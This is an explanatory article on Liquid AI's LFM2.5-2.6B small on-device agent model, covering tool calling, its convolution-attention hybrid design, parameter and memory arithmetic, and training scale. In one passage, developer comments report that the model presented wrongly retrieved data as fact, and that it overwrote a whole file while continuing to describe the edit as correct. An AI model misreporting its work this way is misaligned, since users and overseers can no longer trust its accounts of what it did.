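# LFM2.5-2.6B: Liquid AI's small open-weight model for on-device agents

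## What Liquid AI released on 4 August 2026

LFM2.5-2.6B is a small language model for running agents on phones and laptops. Liquid AI, a Boston company, published it on 4 August 2026 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its parameters, which are numbers set during training. LFM2.5-2.6B has 2.69 billion parameters, and Liquid AI released them as open weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machine under the terms of a licence. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, planning, calling tools such as a search engine or a calendar, and reading the results until the task is done. Many agents send every step to a model in a data centre. Liquid AI built LFM2.5-2.6B so that these steps can stay on the user's device.

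### The release and its claims

Liquid AI released two checkpoints, which are sets of model parameters saved at different points in training. LFM2.5-2.6B-Base comes from pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Liquid AI offers it to developers who want to train it further for their own purposes. LFM2.5-2.6B has also gone through post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and call tools. It handles only text, in 16 languages.

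*LFM2.5-2.6B*, the announcement on Liquid AI's website, lists the software that could run the model from the first day. Liquid AI provided GGUF files for llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary processors; a version for MLX, Apple's framework for its own chips; and a version in ONNX, a format that works across many kinds of hardware. The model also runs on servers through vLLM and SGLang.

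Liquid AI says the model uses less than 2.5 GB of memory. This must be for a quantized copy, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, because the model's 2.69 billion parameters take up about 5.4 GB at the 16-bit precision in the company's sample code. At 4 bits each, they would need about 1.3 GB, plus working memory for the text.

Liquid AI's main claim in the announcement was that LFM2.5-2.6B is competitive with models "nearly four times its size", and often better. The model card, the page that describes the download, rounded this up to "4x larger" and tied the claim to tool use, instruction following and multi-step agent tasks. Liquid AI had compared the model with two Gemma 4 models and two Qwen3.5 models, the smallest of which has 4.7 billion parameters. Only Qwen3.5-9B is close to four times the size of LFM2.5-2.6B, with 9.7 billion parameters to its 2.69 billion, or 3.6 times as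 many. LFM2.5-2.6B and Qwen3.5-9B each won six of the twelve benchmarks (standard tests) in the announcement. "Competitive" is a fair description of that result, though Liquid AI ran all the tests itself.

On the model card, Liquid AI recommends LFM2.5-2.6B for agents, tool use, long documents, data extraction, and answering questions from passages retrieved by a search. It advises against knowledge-heavy tasks and agentic coding, in which a model writes and edits software through tools. In *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* (2026), posted on Hugging Face the same day, the company says developers should "reach for something bigger" for coding. The warning about knowledge-heavy tasks follows from the model's small size. In *LFM2.5-8B-A1B*, the announcement of an earlier model, Liquid AI wrote that models with few parameters can store only limited knowledge and so invent more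 answers. In most of the recommended uses, a tool or document supplies the facts, and the model needs only to find and handle them.

### How a tool call works

The model card includes a small example with most of the parts of an agent. A developer wants the model to answer questions about job applicants. The system prompt, the text the developer places before the conversation, lists the tools in JSON, a common format for structured data. The only tool is a function named `get_candidate_status`, which has a one-line description and one required argument, the candidate's ID.

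The user asks for the current status of candidate 12345, which could not be in the model's parameters. The model first writes its reasoning, which Liquid AI leaves out of the printed example, and then writes the tool call `get_candidate_status(candidate_id="12345")`. Two special tokens mark the start and end of the call. The call is only text, and the model has no connection to the recruitment system.

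The harness, the software around the model, handles the connection. It finds the marked call, runs the function and adds the result to the conversation as a new message. In the example, the result shows that candidate 12345 has an interview on 20 November 2023 for a clinical research associate post. The model then runs again on the longer conversation and reports this in a sentence for the user. The harness stops there because that sentence contains no further call. Liquid AI's developer guide, *Tool Use*, divides the same exchange into four steps (define, generate, execute, regenerate) and uses a mock function in place of a real recruitment database.

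The model acts as an agent when the harness repeats this cycle, so that the result of one call can lead to the next. To remind every candidate with an interview this week, the model would need to request a list, then perhaps look up each address, then send each message. Liquid AI's *Function Calling & Agents* defines an agent as this loop, and its sample code stops after five rounds in case the model never gives a plain answer. Developers rarely have to write such code themselves, because they can use ready-made harnesses such as OpenClaw, Hermes Agent and Pi with a copy of LFM2.5-2.6B on the same machine. Liquid AI also ran part of the model's training inside OpenClaw, Hermes Agent and other harnesses.

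The tool list, the question, and every call and result have to fit into the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. LFM2.5-2.6B has a context window of 131,072 tokens (128K). Reading the text in the window is called prefill, and writing the answer token by token is called decoding. To avoid rereading everything in each round, the software can keep intermediate results for the earlier tokens in the KV cache, which grows with the length of the text.

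All of this is scarce on a small device, so Liquid AI advises developers to have tools return only the fields the model needs. It also says that three to eight well-described tools work far better than thirty vague ones. The company did demonstrate a desktop agent with 67 tools on a single laptop in May, though with a different model, LFM2.5-8B-A1B.

LFM2.5-2.6B reasons before every answer, even when the question is simple. The chat template, which arranges the conversation into the form the model expects, opens a reasoning passage at the start of each reply. The user waits longer as a result, because the model has to decode the reasoning before the answer begins. Liquid AI had explained the choice in May, when it made LFM2.5-8B-A1B "reasoning-only" too. That model is a mixture of experts, which uses only about 1 billion of its 8 billion parameters for any one token, and the company argued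 that each token of reasoning therefore took little computation. The argument does not apply directly to LFM2.5-2.6B, which Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B* developer documentation page describes as dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. In practice, the difference in speed looks small. On an Apple M5 Max laptop chip, the company measured 253 tokens per second for the May model and 220 for the August one.

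Such a loop can also carry a mistake forward. One developer, commenting on Liquid AI's Hugging Face article, described a run in which the model pulled data through a tool in the wrong format and then presented the wrong data as fact. Gemma 4 E4B, one of the models in the company's comparison, did not make that error in a similar run. The developer wondered whether a stricter prompt would have prevented it. Another commenter reported that the model overwrote a whole file and kept describing the edit as correct, even after rereading the file. These are two anecdotes, with no count of how often such runs succeed, but they involve the work Liquid AI recommends the model for.

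### Why run an agent on the device

Liquid AI's first argument for running agents on the user's own hardware is cost. Cloud providers charge by the token, and agents use many tokens because each round adds more reasoning and more results to read. Running the model locally avoids that fee, and the company envisions agents working through millions of tokens in the background "at no marginal cost". The user still pays for electricity, and the work drains the battery and takes time. At 30 tokens per second, the speed Liquid AI reports for a phone, writing a million tokens takes more than nine hours, compared with about an hour and a quarter on the M5 Max. Round-the-clock agents are therefore more realistic on a good laptop than on a phone.

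The second argument is privacy. The model can process data like the recruitment records in the example without sending them to an outside company. But the degree of privacy depends on the agent's tools, because an agent that searches the web still sends its queries to somebody else's server.

A local model also works without a network connection and doesn't have to wait for a distant server to reply, and carmakers care about both. According to Mercedes-Benz's *Next Generation in-car intelligence* (2026), the carmaker announced a multi-year partnership with Liquid AI on 23 April 2026 to put models into its cars in North America. Mercedes-Benz wanted its voice assistant to process speech in the car, alongside the cloud models it already used, and aimed for a first production version in the second half of 2026.

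A model running on a phone is limited to that phone's hardware, whereas a data centre can assign more machines to a hard task. Jeffrey Li, Liquid AI's chief operating officer, made this point in an interview reported in October in *Liquid AI builds personal AI around device-level context* (Anthony, 2026). Li thinks personal AI belongs in phones, watches and cars because they collect so much information about their owners. But he also said that many assumptions behind today's harnesses "no longer hold at the edge", meaning on devices outside the data centre. One of his examples was storing an agent's information about its user in a text file that only ever grows. Liquid AI instead uses its own models to decide what to keep and how to compress it.

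### The company and its earlier models

Liquid AI began as a spinoff from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where its founders, Ramin Hasani, Mathias Lechner, Alexander Amini and Daniela Rus, were researchers at the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. They announced the company on 6 December 2023, and Liquid AI (2023) reported seed funding of $37.6 million. A year later, SiliconANGLE's *Liquid AI raises $250M led by AMD* (2024) put the 2023 seed funding at $46.6 million, and neither source explains the difference. The chipmaker AMD led the later $250 million round, which valued the company at $2.3 billion, according to Maginative's *AMD Leads $250M Investment in Liquid AI, Betting on Worm-Inspired AI Architecture*.

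The worm in that headline is a nematode, whose brain inspired the founders' research. They called their systems liquid neural networks, "liquid" standing for flexibility, as one of the team explained in McKinsey's *The case for liquid foundation models*. In work from 2018 and 2020 they developed liquid time-constant networks. These are recurrent networks, which carry a running state forward as new input arrives. In the liquid kind that state evolves in continuous time, and gates that depend on the input control how it changes. (The sample question on the LFM2.5-2.6B model card is "What is C. elegans?", C. elegans being the nematode that biologists study most.)

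The 2026 model is less closely related to these networks than the company's name suggests. It keeps input-dependent gates but uses short convolutions and attention layers instead of the early networks' recurrence. According to Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM2*, the company made this change because the processors in phones and similar devices, and the software libraries for them, already run convolutions well.

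LFM stands for Liquid Foundation Model. The first LFMs appeared on 30 September 2024 and ranged from 1.3 billion parameters, for phones, to about 40 billion. Since then the company has concentrated on small models. It releases the weights for free and sells custom versions and deployment help to larger businesses. In 2025 it said it was working with many Fortune 500 companies but did not name them. AMD has been both a technical partner and an investor. When LFM2.5 came out, Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM2.5* named AMD and Nexa AI as launch partners, which were adapting the models to NPUs, the AI chips now built into phones and laptops.

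The dates in the table come from Liquid AI's *News and Updates*, which also lists many vision, audio and search models that the table omits.

| Date | Release | Parameters | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | LFM2 | 350 million, 700 million and 1.2 billion | New layer design for the processors in phones and laptops |
| 23 September 2025 | LFM2-2.6B | 2.6 billion | Largest LFM2 model up to then, tuned for English and Japanese |
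| 5 January 2026 | LFM2.5 | 1.2 billion (text models) | Longer pre-training and much more reinforcement learning |
| 28 May 2026 | LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 8 billion, about 1 billion in use per token | Reasoning before every answer, 128K context window |
| 4 August 2026 | LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.69 billion | Training inside agent harnesses |

The August model has two forerunners in this list. LFM2-2.6B is the same size, but Liquid AI promoted it mainly for school mathematics and instruction following and did not mention agents. Liquid AI described LFM2.5-8B-A1B as "a first step" towards private agents on the device, but it needs more than twice the memory, just under 6 GB by the company's figures. LFM2.5-2.6B has the same purpose at the smaller size. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) announced a successor family on 27 October. All five releases in the table build on the layer design that Liquid AI introduced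 with LFM2 in July 2025.

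## The network design, settled in 2025

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers (2,048 in LFM2.5-2.6B) and passes it through a stack of layers. One part of each layer mixes information between tokens, so that a token's numbers depend on the tokens before it. The other part, the feed-forward network, processes each token separately. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, attention does all the mixing by comparing each token with every earlier one. This takes more computation as the text gets longer, which is a problem on a phone. Hybrid models therefore use a kind of mixing that needs less computation in most layers and keep attention in the rest. For LFM2, Liquid AI had to decide which alternative to attention to use and how many attention layers to keep.

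### The search on real devices

Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), which came out five months after the first LFM2 models, describes how the company chose the network design. The company ran a "hardware-in-the-loop" search, which tested candidate designs on actual phones and laptops instead of estimating their speed.

To measure quality, Liquid AI trained each candidate on the same reference dataset and scored it on more than 50 internal evaluations. These covered factual recall, multi-step reasoning, instruction following, several languages, tool use, mathematics and long texts. To measure speed, it recorded the time to first token, the time per token while decoding, and the prefill rate. It also recorded peak memory use with context windows of 4K and 32K tokens.

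The devices were a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra phone and a laptop with AMD's Ryzen HX 370 chip. Each handled one request at a time on its CPU, using quantized models and the software that Liquid AI planned to support at release. The company rejected any candidate that exceeded a device's limits on waiting time, decoding time or memory. It ranked the rest by how far they pushed out the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that no other design beats on quality, speed and memory at once.

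Liquid AI's researchers had already built an automated search for network designs. *STAR* (Thomas, Parnichkun and colleagues, 2024) encoded each network as a string of digits and treated the string as a genome. The program scored a population of networks, picked good ones as parents, spliced pairs of parents together, changed some digits at random, and repeated the cycle. It scored networks on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and on either parameter count or cache size. The method worked well by these measures. Seven of the eight networks evolved for a small cache were at least as good as standard hybrids, with caches up to 37% smaller.

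Liquid AI found that perplexity and cache size did not reliably predict how well a model performed on tasks, or how fast it ran and how much memory it used on a device. For LFM2, it measured these directly instead, and reports that this mattered much more than the choice of search method or the range of candidate layers. In its July 2025 announcement, Liquid AI had described the LFM2 search as a modified version of STAR with the same two replacements.

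A search that ranks layers by operation count or cache size can favour the slower layer on some chips, as a later test by other researchers showed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs*, ran Qwen3.5-2B on a Huawei Ascend 310P, an AI chip for devices outside the data centre. Most of that model's layers use linear attention, which replaces the growing cache with a running summary of fixed size. On an input of 4,096 tokens, a linear-attention layer needed 8.7 times fewer multiplications than a full-attention layer but took about three times as long. The chip spent more than half of that time moving data to and from main memory.

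### What the search selected

At every model size, Liquid AI settled on gated short convolutions in most layers and grouped-query attention (GQA) in a small minority.

The candidates had included far more elaborate layers, but none of them ended up in LFM2. Some were state-space layers such as Mamba, which carry a running summary of the text from token to token. Others used linear attention or sliding-window attention, which compares a token only with its recent neighbours. The company's own inventions were also considered, including a descendant of the founders' liquid time-constant networks and Liquid-S4, a state-space layer built on the same idea.

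Many of the elaborate layers already contain a short convolution alongside their long-range part, so Liquid AI also tested versions that kept only the convolution, to find out which part produced the gains. The convolution was enough when the stack also had a few attention layers. Adding linear attention, state-space layers or more convolutions did not improve the overall quality score under the same device limits, and it usually made the model slower or increased its memory use.

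The three smallest LFM2 models have 16 layers, 10 with convolutions and 6 with attention. LFM2-2.6B and LFM2.5-2.6B both have 30, 22 with convolutions and 8 with attention. The layer order also seems to be the same in both. KikoCis's *LFM2.5-2.6B-GGUF*, a third-party conversion that appeared two days after the release, shows attention at layers 3, 6, 10, 14, 18, 22, 25 and 28, with two or three convolution layers between consecutive attention layers.

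### Three tokens through a convolution block

A convolution slides a small set of weights, the kernel, along a sequence and adds up the values it covers. In LFM2 the kernel covers three tokens, the current one and the two before it. Liquid AI defines the whole block in four steps:

```
(B, C, h~) = Linear(h)
y = B * h~
z = Conv_3(y)
o = Linear_out(C * z)
```

The input h holds 2,048 numbers for each token. The first step multiplies them by a learned matrix and splits the result into three lists of 2,048 numbers: the content h~ and two gates, B and C. The star multiplies two lists entry by entry. B scales the content before the convolution, and C scales the convolution's output. Linear_out, another learned matrix, mixes each token's 2,048 entries to produce the block's output, o.

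The block computes its gates from each token's own numbers, so it can pass on one token's content and suppress another's, whereas an ordinary convolution applies the same weights to every token. The convolution handles each of the 2,048 entries separately, with three weights for each, so a reader can follow a single entry by hand.

Suppose a text begins "did not apply" and each word is one token. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the kernel's weights are 1 for the current token, 0.5 for the token before it and 0.25 for the one before that.

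| Token | h~ | B | y = B × h~ | z | C | C × z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| did | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 | 2 |
| not | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 | 0 | 0 |
| apply | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 = 4 | 2 | 8 |

At "did", the convolution has no earlier words to add. At "not", C is 0, so this entry contributes nothing to the output there. The content of "not" still reaches "apply", because the convolution works on y, before the multiplication by C. At "apply", all three words contribute, and C doubles the sum. When a fourth token arrives, "did" drops out of the window.

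While decoding, the block therefore needs to store only the last two values of y for each entry and never has to reprocess the earlier text.

### Why attention is still needed

A convolution layer can carry information forward by at most two tokens, so all 22 together can carry it at most 44 tokens, or a few lines of text. Liquid AI describes the short convolutions as systems "converging to zero after a finite time", meaning a token's influence vanishes completely after a few steps.

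An agent constantly needs text from further back than convolutions alone can reach. In the recruitment example on the model card, the model has to copy the ID 12345 from the user's question into the tool call, after reasoning that could run to hundreds of tokens. It also has to copy the function's name from the tool list, which is even further back.

Thomas and colleagues put both kinds of layer into one notation, which makes the difference clear. Each layer gives an earlier token j some weight when it computes the result for a later token i. In the gated convolution that weight is

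```
C_i × K_(i−j) × B_j
```

where K is the kernel. K depends only on the distance between the tokens, and in LFM2 it is zero for any distance above two. The gates can turn a nearby token up or down, but they can't reach a distant one.

In attention, the weight depends on how well the two tokens match. The later token produces a query and each earlier token produces a key, both short lists of numbers. The layer multiplies the query and key entry by entry and adds up the products, and a high total gives the earlier token a large weight. The layer then multiplies each token's value, another list of numbers, by its weight and adds up the results. A token 50,000 positions back can dominate the result if its key matches the query.

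State-space and linear-attention layers can in principle retain information from any earlier token, but only in a running summary of fixed size. Liquid AI cites studies in which models without ordinary attention did worse at finding distant facts, recalling several associations at once and copying text.

Even hybrids seem to rely on attention, rather than such layers, to use distant text. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small hybrids in which half the layers used full attention and half used a cheaper method. They then restricted one kind of layer at a time to roughly the last 2,048 tokens. Restricting the attention layers made the models much worse at predictions that depend on distant text, while restricting the cheaper layers changed little, even when those layers used Gated DeltaNet, an advanced form of linear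 attention.

In another test, they hid a fact in a long text and trained a simple classifier on each layer's output to recover it. Its accuracy rose almost only at attention layers in the middle of the stack. The models had around 0.2 billion parameters, and none relied on short convolutions alone. If anything, the conclusion is more likely to hold for LFM2, because a convolution with a three-token kernel cannot carry a fact across thousands of tokens.

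### Counting the parameters

Liquid AI published the dimensions of LFM2-2.6B in 2025, so we can check how much of its design LFM2.5-2.6B keeps. The model's width is 2,048. The feed-forward network in each layer uses three matrices to expand these 2,048 numbers to 10,752 and then reduce them to 2,048 again. A convolution block has an input matrix of 2,048 × 6,144, an output matrix of 2,048 × 2,048 and three kernel weights per channel. An attention block has two matrices of 2,048 × 2,048, for the queries and the output, and two of 2,048 × 512, for the keys and values.

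The last large item is the vocabulary, which has one list of 2,048 numbers for each token. The model uses this table both to read tokens and to choose the next one, so it counts only once. With the 128,000-token vocabulary of 2026, the sum is:

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward networks | 30 × 3 × 2,048 × 10,752 | 1,981,808,640 |
| Convolution blocks | 22 × (2,048 × 6,144 + 2,048 × 2,048 + 3 × 2,048) | 369,233,920 |
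| Attention blocks | 8 × (2 × 2,048 × 2,048 + 2 × 2,048 × 512 + 128) | 83,887,104 |
| Scaling factors between the parts | 61 × 2,048 | 124,928 |
| Vocabulary | 128,000 × 2,048 | 262,144,000 |
| Total | | 2,697,198,592 |

The 128 in the attention row stands for scaling factors that keep queries and keys within a stable range.

With the older model's vocabulary of 65,536, the same method gives a total of 2,569,272,320 parameters, exactly the number on Liquid AI's card for that model, *LFM2-2.6B*. For the new model, the method gives 2.697 billion, which fits the 2.69 billion on its card if Liquid AI cut off the last digit instead of rounding up. The larger vocabulary accounts for the whole difference between the two models, about 128 million parameters.

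Other published figures support this. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B-MLX*, the version for Apple chips, includes a 16-bit copy of 5.02 GB. At two bytes each, 2,697,198,592 parameters take up 5.02 GB if a gigabyte means 2³⁰ bytes, as it often does in file listings. *LFM2.5-2.6B-GGUF*, a conversion by nicolasembleton, lists the same width and the same numbers of layers and attention heads. It omits the feed-forward size, but changing that by even 256 would shift the total by 47 million parameters, too much to match the model card. KikoCis's conversion contains 266 separate blocks of parameters, the number expected from 22 convolution layers, 8 attention layers, one shared vocabulary table and a final scaling step. The 2025 dimensions therefore probably carried over unchanged.

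The feed-forward networks hold about 73% of the parameters and the attention blocks only 3%. The search mainly concerned the remaining parts, which determine how tokens mix. Each convolution block has 16.8 million parameters, compared with 10.5 million for an attention block, and needs more multiplications per token on short texts, even though it is considered the lighter of the two.

Attention requires more computation as the text grows, because each new token needs another 4,096 multiplications for every earlier token. At about 1,500 tokens, an attention block and a convolution block need the same number of multiplications per new token. With a full window of 131,072 tokens, the attention block needs more than 30 times as many. The design suits agents because their tool lists and instructions can take up 1,500 tokens before the user types anything.

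### The KV cache

Attention also takes up memory, because its layers store the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache. LFM2's attention layers have 32 query heads, each of which compares tokens separately. With GQA, every four query heads share keys and values, so a layer stores 8 key-value pairs for each token instead of 32. Each key and each value has 64 numbers.

At 16 bits, or two bytes per number, the memory for one token in one layer is

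```
8 × 64 × 2 × 2 bytes = 2,048 bytes = 2 KiB
```

where the first 2 stands for key and value. (A KiB is 1,024 bytes, and a GiB is 2³⁰ bytes, about 7% more than a gigabyte.) Eight attention layers need 16 KiB per token, which comes to 2 GiB for 131,072 tokens. If all 30 layers used attention, the cache would take 60 KiB per token and 7.5 GiB in total, more than many phones could spare. The sharing of keys and values matters just as much: with a separate set for each query head, the eight attention layers alone would need 8 GiB. The 22 convolution layers together need only about 176 KiB, however long the text is.

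KikoCis also calculated the cache size and got the same result, 2.15 GB in decimal units. Storing the cache in 8 bits instead of 16 would halve its size.

A 2 GiB cache is still large for a small device. With a full window, it would take up more memory than the model's parameters, which need about 1.3 GB at 4 bits. In its 2025 search, Liquid AI measured memory only up to 32K tokens, a quarter of the 2026 model's window. The cache is 512 MiB at that length, and the company wrote that LFM2 did best on "short to medium context interactions". A search at the full window length might have led to fewer attention layers, or to a different way of storing their keys and values.

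### Speeds in 2025

For the technical report, Liquid AI timed the finished models on a newer phone, the Samsung Galaxy S25. It ran every model with llama.cpp on the CPU, in a 4-bit format, on texts of about 1,000 and 4,000 tokens. The table gives tokens per second for LFM2-2.6B and some of the 3-to-4-billion-parameter models the company compared it with.

| Model | Prefill, 1K | Prefill, 4K | Decode, 1K | Decode, 4K |
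|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-2.6B | 143 | 116 | 33.8 | 30.0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98 | 66 | 26.1 | 19.2 |
| Granite-4.0-H-Micro | 83 | 77 | 24.9 | 23.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79 | 51 | 24.2 | 15.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72 | 63 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57 | 35 | 17.2 | 11.4 |

LFM2-2.6B was the fastest in every column. On the shorter text, it decoded 33.8 tokens per second, almost twice Qwen3-4B's 17.2. On the Ryzen laptop chip, the figures were 50.3 and 31.0.

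Part of this lead comes from LFM2-2.6B's smaller size. Qwen3-4B has more than one and a half times as many parameters, and a model has to read all of its parameters from memory for each token it writes. If decoding speed were inversely proportional to parameter count, the difference in size would explain most of the lead on the 1K text. LFM2-2.6B would still be about 25% faster there and about 70% faster on the 4K text. Between the two lengths, Qwen3-4B lost a third of its decoding speed and LFM2-2.6B lost 11%. A smaller slowdown is expected from a model with attention in only 8 of its 30 layers.

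Other hybrids slowed down even less. IBM's Granite-4.0-H-Micro, which uses Mamba-2 state-space layers, slowed by 6%, and Gemma-3-4B, which limits most of its attention to a sliding window, slowed by 2%. The fairest comparison with a state-space hybrid is between LFM2-350M and Granite-4.0-H-350M, which are about the same size. LFM2-350M was faster at both lengths on the phone, but its lead in prefill shrank from 36% on the 1K text to 11% on the 4K text. These tests used much shorter contexts than agents do, so they can't show which design is faster at 32K tokens or beyond.

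### Would other layers have helped?

Liquid AI claims that state-space and linear-attention layers add nothing once a model has short convolutions and a few attention layers. It did not publish the rejected designs' scores, the number of candidates, the device limits or the size of the trial models. The 50 or so evaluations are also internal, so nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison.

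Work by Qiao and colleagues makes the claim more plausible. They compared six hybrids, three with sliding windows of different lengths and three with state-space or linear-attention layers. All six predicted ordinary text about equally well. They differed on long texts early in training, but the gap shrank with more training. The longest runs used 1,000 tokens per parameter, and LFM2-2.6B had nearly 4,000. If the pattern also holds for larger models and for convolutions, the type of low-compute layer should make little difference to the quality of a model trained for so long, and speed becomes a good reason to choose the simplest one.

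Qiao and colleagues also found that the hybrids with the longest sliding windows were slowest to learn long-range retrieval. They argue that a long window already supplies most of the context needed to predict the next token, so training does less to teach the attention layers to retrieve from further back. A three-token convolution covers so little text that the model must rely on its attention layers for almost all earlier context. That may have helped the convolution in Liquid AI's trials, especially if these were short, though nobody has tested this directly.

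Other laboratories still use the more elaborate layers. According to Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3.5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash all use linear attention. Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 have three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and is meant for data centres, where the trade-offs are different. But the Qwen3.5 family starts at 0.8 billion parameters and includes the 4B and 9B models that Liquid AI compared with LFM2.5-2.6B. Qwen's developers evidently think linear attention is worth using in small models too, or prefer to use one design for all sizes.

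The speed of these layers also depends on the software. On the Ascend chip, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the code for linear attention without changing the calculation, and whole requests ran up to twice as fast. A search using their code might rank the candidates differently from one using the standard code. Liquid AI's search had this kind of bias because it measured each layer with the software available in 2025, which already handled convolutions well. That is sensible for a company that wants to ship a product, but it makes the result weaker evidence of which layer is better in general.

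Evidence on the short convolution itself is mixed. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) found that adding short convolutions to a pre-trained model with 8 billion parameters brought no gain, and that training failed to converge for one with 1.7 billion. LFM2 had its convolutions from the start of training, so this result does not contradict Liquid AI's, but it suggests that developers can't simply add the layer to an existing model.

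Liquid AI limited its claim about the design to single requests on phone and laptop CPUs, and did not call it optimal for servers, graphics chips or NPUs. The company expected to revisit the architecture as software for small devices improved, but it kept the LFM2 design for LFM2.5-2.6B in August 2026.

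## Pre-training, vocabulary and context length

Liquid AI kept the LFM2 network design for LFM2.5-2.6B, but trained the model on more than three times as much text as LFM2-2.6B, doubled the vocabulary and quadrupled the context window. *LFM2.5-2.6B-Base*, the model card for the base checkpoint, already lists the larger figures, so these changes came before post-training.

### From 10 trillion tokens to 34 trillion

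LFM2-2.6B went through about 10 trillion tokens in 2025, plus another trillion of higher-quality text at the end. In January 2026, Liquid AI announced 28 trillion for the first LFM2.5 models, which have 1.2 billion parameters. For LFM2.5-2.6B the figure is about 34 trillion:

```
34 × 10^12 tokens / (2.69 × 10^9 parameters) ≈ 12,600 tokens per parameter
```

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the common rule that a training run takes 6 × parameters × tokens operations. Reading one token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

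```
6 × 2.69 × 10^9 × 34 × 10^12 ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 operations
```

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-2.6B | 2.57 billion | 10 trillion | 3,900 | 1.5 × 10²³ |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 1.17 billion | 28 trillion | 23,900 | 2.0 × 10²³ |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.69 billion | 34 trillion | 12,600 | 5.5 × 10²³ |

If a data-centre chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, 1,000 of them would need about 16 days for the last row. LFM2.5-8B-A1B was trained on more text, 38 trillion tokens, but it uses only about 1.5 billion parameters per token by the company's more exact count. The rule gives 3.4 × 10²³ operations for it, so the 2.6B model probably took more computation to train than the 8B one.

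The estimate is rough and leaves out both post-training and the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers. Those comparisons would add about 2.5% on texts of 4,096 tokens, the length Liquid AI used for most of LFM2's pre-training. The order of magnitude should still be right, and some of the legal duties attached to the model depend on it.

The rule also ignores any help from a second model. LFM2 learned partly by distillation, in which a student model imitates a teacher's probabilities for the next token as well as learning from the text itself. The teacher was an internal version of LFM1-7B, an older Liquid AI model. For each position in the text, the company used only the teacher's 32 likeliest tokens, to save storage, and Liquid AI split the training objective into two parts:

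```
loss = D(teacher's total for the 32, student's total for the same 32)
     + teacher's total × D(teacher's shares within the 32, student's shares)
```

D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the teacher gives its 32 tokens 95% of the probability and the student gives them 80%, the first part pushes the student towards 95%. The second part trains it to divide that total among the 32. Softening the probabilities makes the less likely tokens count for more. Liquid AI does this only in the second part, because softening an incomplete list directly can make training unstable.

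Running a 7-billion-parameter teacher over 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, nearly as many as training LFM2-2.6B, though the teacher's outputs could be reused to train several students. Liquid AI has not said whether it used a teacher for the additional tokens in 2026.

### Why train a small model for so long

LFM2.5-2.6B was trained on 34 trillion tokens, far more than the best-known rule for training language models recommends for a model this small. The rule comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which used more than 400 training runs to study how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. It concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. In practice this means about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and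 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At that ratio, LFM2.5-2.6B would have been trained on 54 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the actual number.

At 20 tokens per parameter, the same 5.5 × 10²³ operations would train a model with about 68 billion parameters on 1.35 trillion tokens, almost the same parameter and token counts as Chinchilla. By the 2022 rule, that model would predict text better. But its parameters would take up 34 GB at 4 bits instead of 1.3 GB, and each token would need about 25 times as much computation, so it could not run on a phone.

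The 2022 rule accounts only for the compute used in training. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) also included the compute used to run the model. They found that a developer who expects around a billion requests should train a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends, because the compute saved over all those requests exceeds the extra compute used in training.

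The case for more training is even stronger for Liquid AI, which pays to train the model once, while users run it on their own devices. A larger model would take up more memory, respond more slowly and use more battery on every device. The device therefore largely fixes the model's size in advance, and more training is one of the few ways left to improve it.

Each additional token helps less, however. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. But formulas fitted only to ordinary ratios overestimated how much extra text helps at very high ones. LFM2.5-2.6B's ratio of 12,600 is slightly beyond the range they tested. The base model's card has no benchmark scores, so outsiders can't separate the effect of the extra 24 trillion tokens from that of the new post-training. Liquid AI apparently still considers the ratio worthwhile,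 since it trained LFM3-1.7B, the October successor, on 22 trillion tokens, or about 12,900 per parameter.

### Why Liquid AI enlarged the vocabulary

A tokenizer is a program that splits text into tokens. LFM2's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single bytes, the units in which computers store text. To build the vocabulary, a program repeatedly merges the two neighbouring tokens that occur together most often in a sample of text into a new token, until the vocabulary is full. Languages that are rare in the sample get few merges, so their words stay split into small pieces.

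Liquid AI built the original vocabulary of 65,536 tokens mainly for English, code and a few other languages. In the company's May 2026 measurements, an average token covered 4.06 characters of English but only 0.67 characters of Thai, or about three tokens for every two characters. This inefficiency mattered more once Liquid AI wanted to support Thai, Hindi and Vietnamese. LFM2-2.6B officially supported eight languages, and LFM2.5-2.6B supports sixteen.

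Splitting text this finely slows decoding and uses more of the context window. A Thai document of 100,000 characters would take about 149,000 tokens with the old tokenizer, too many even for the new 128K window. With the new tokenizer, it takes about 44,000.

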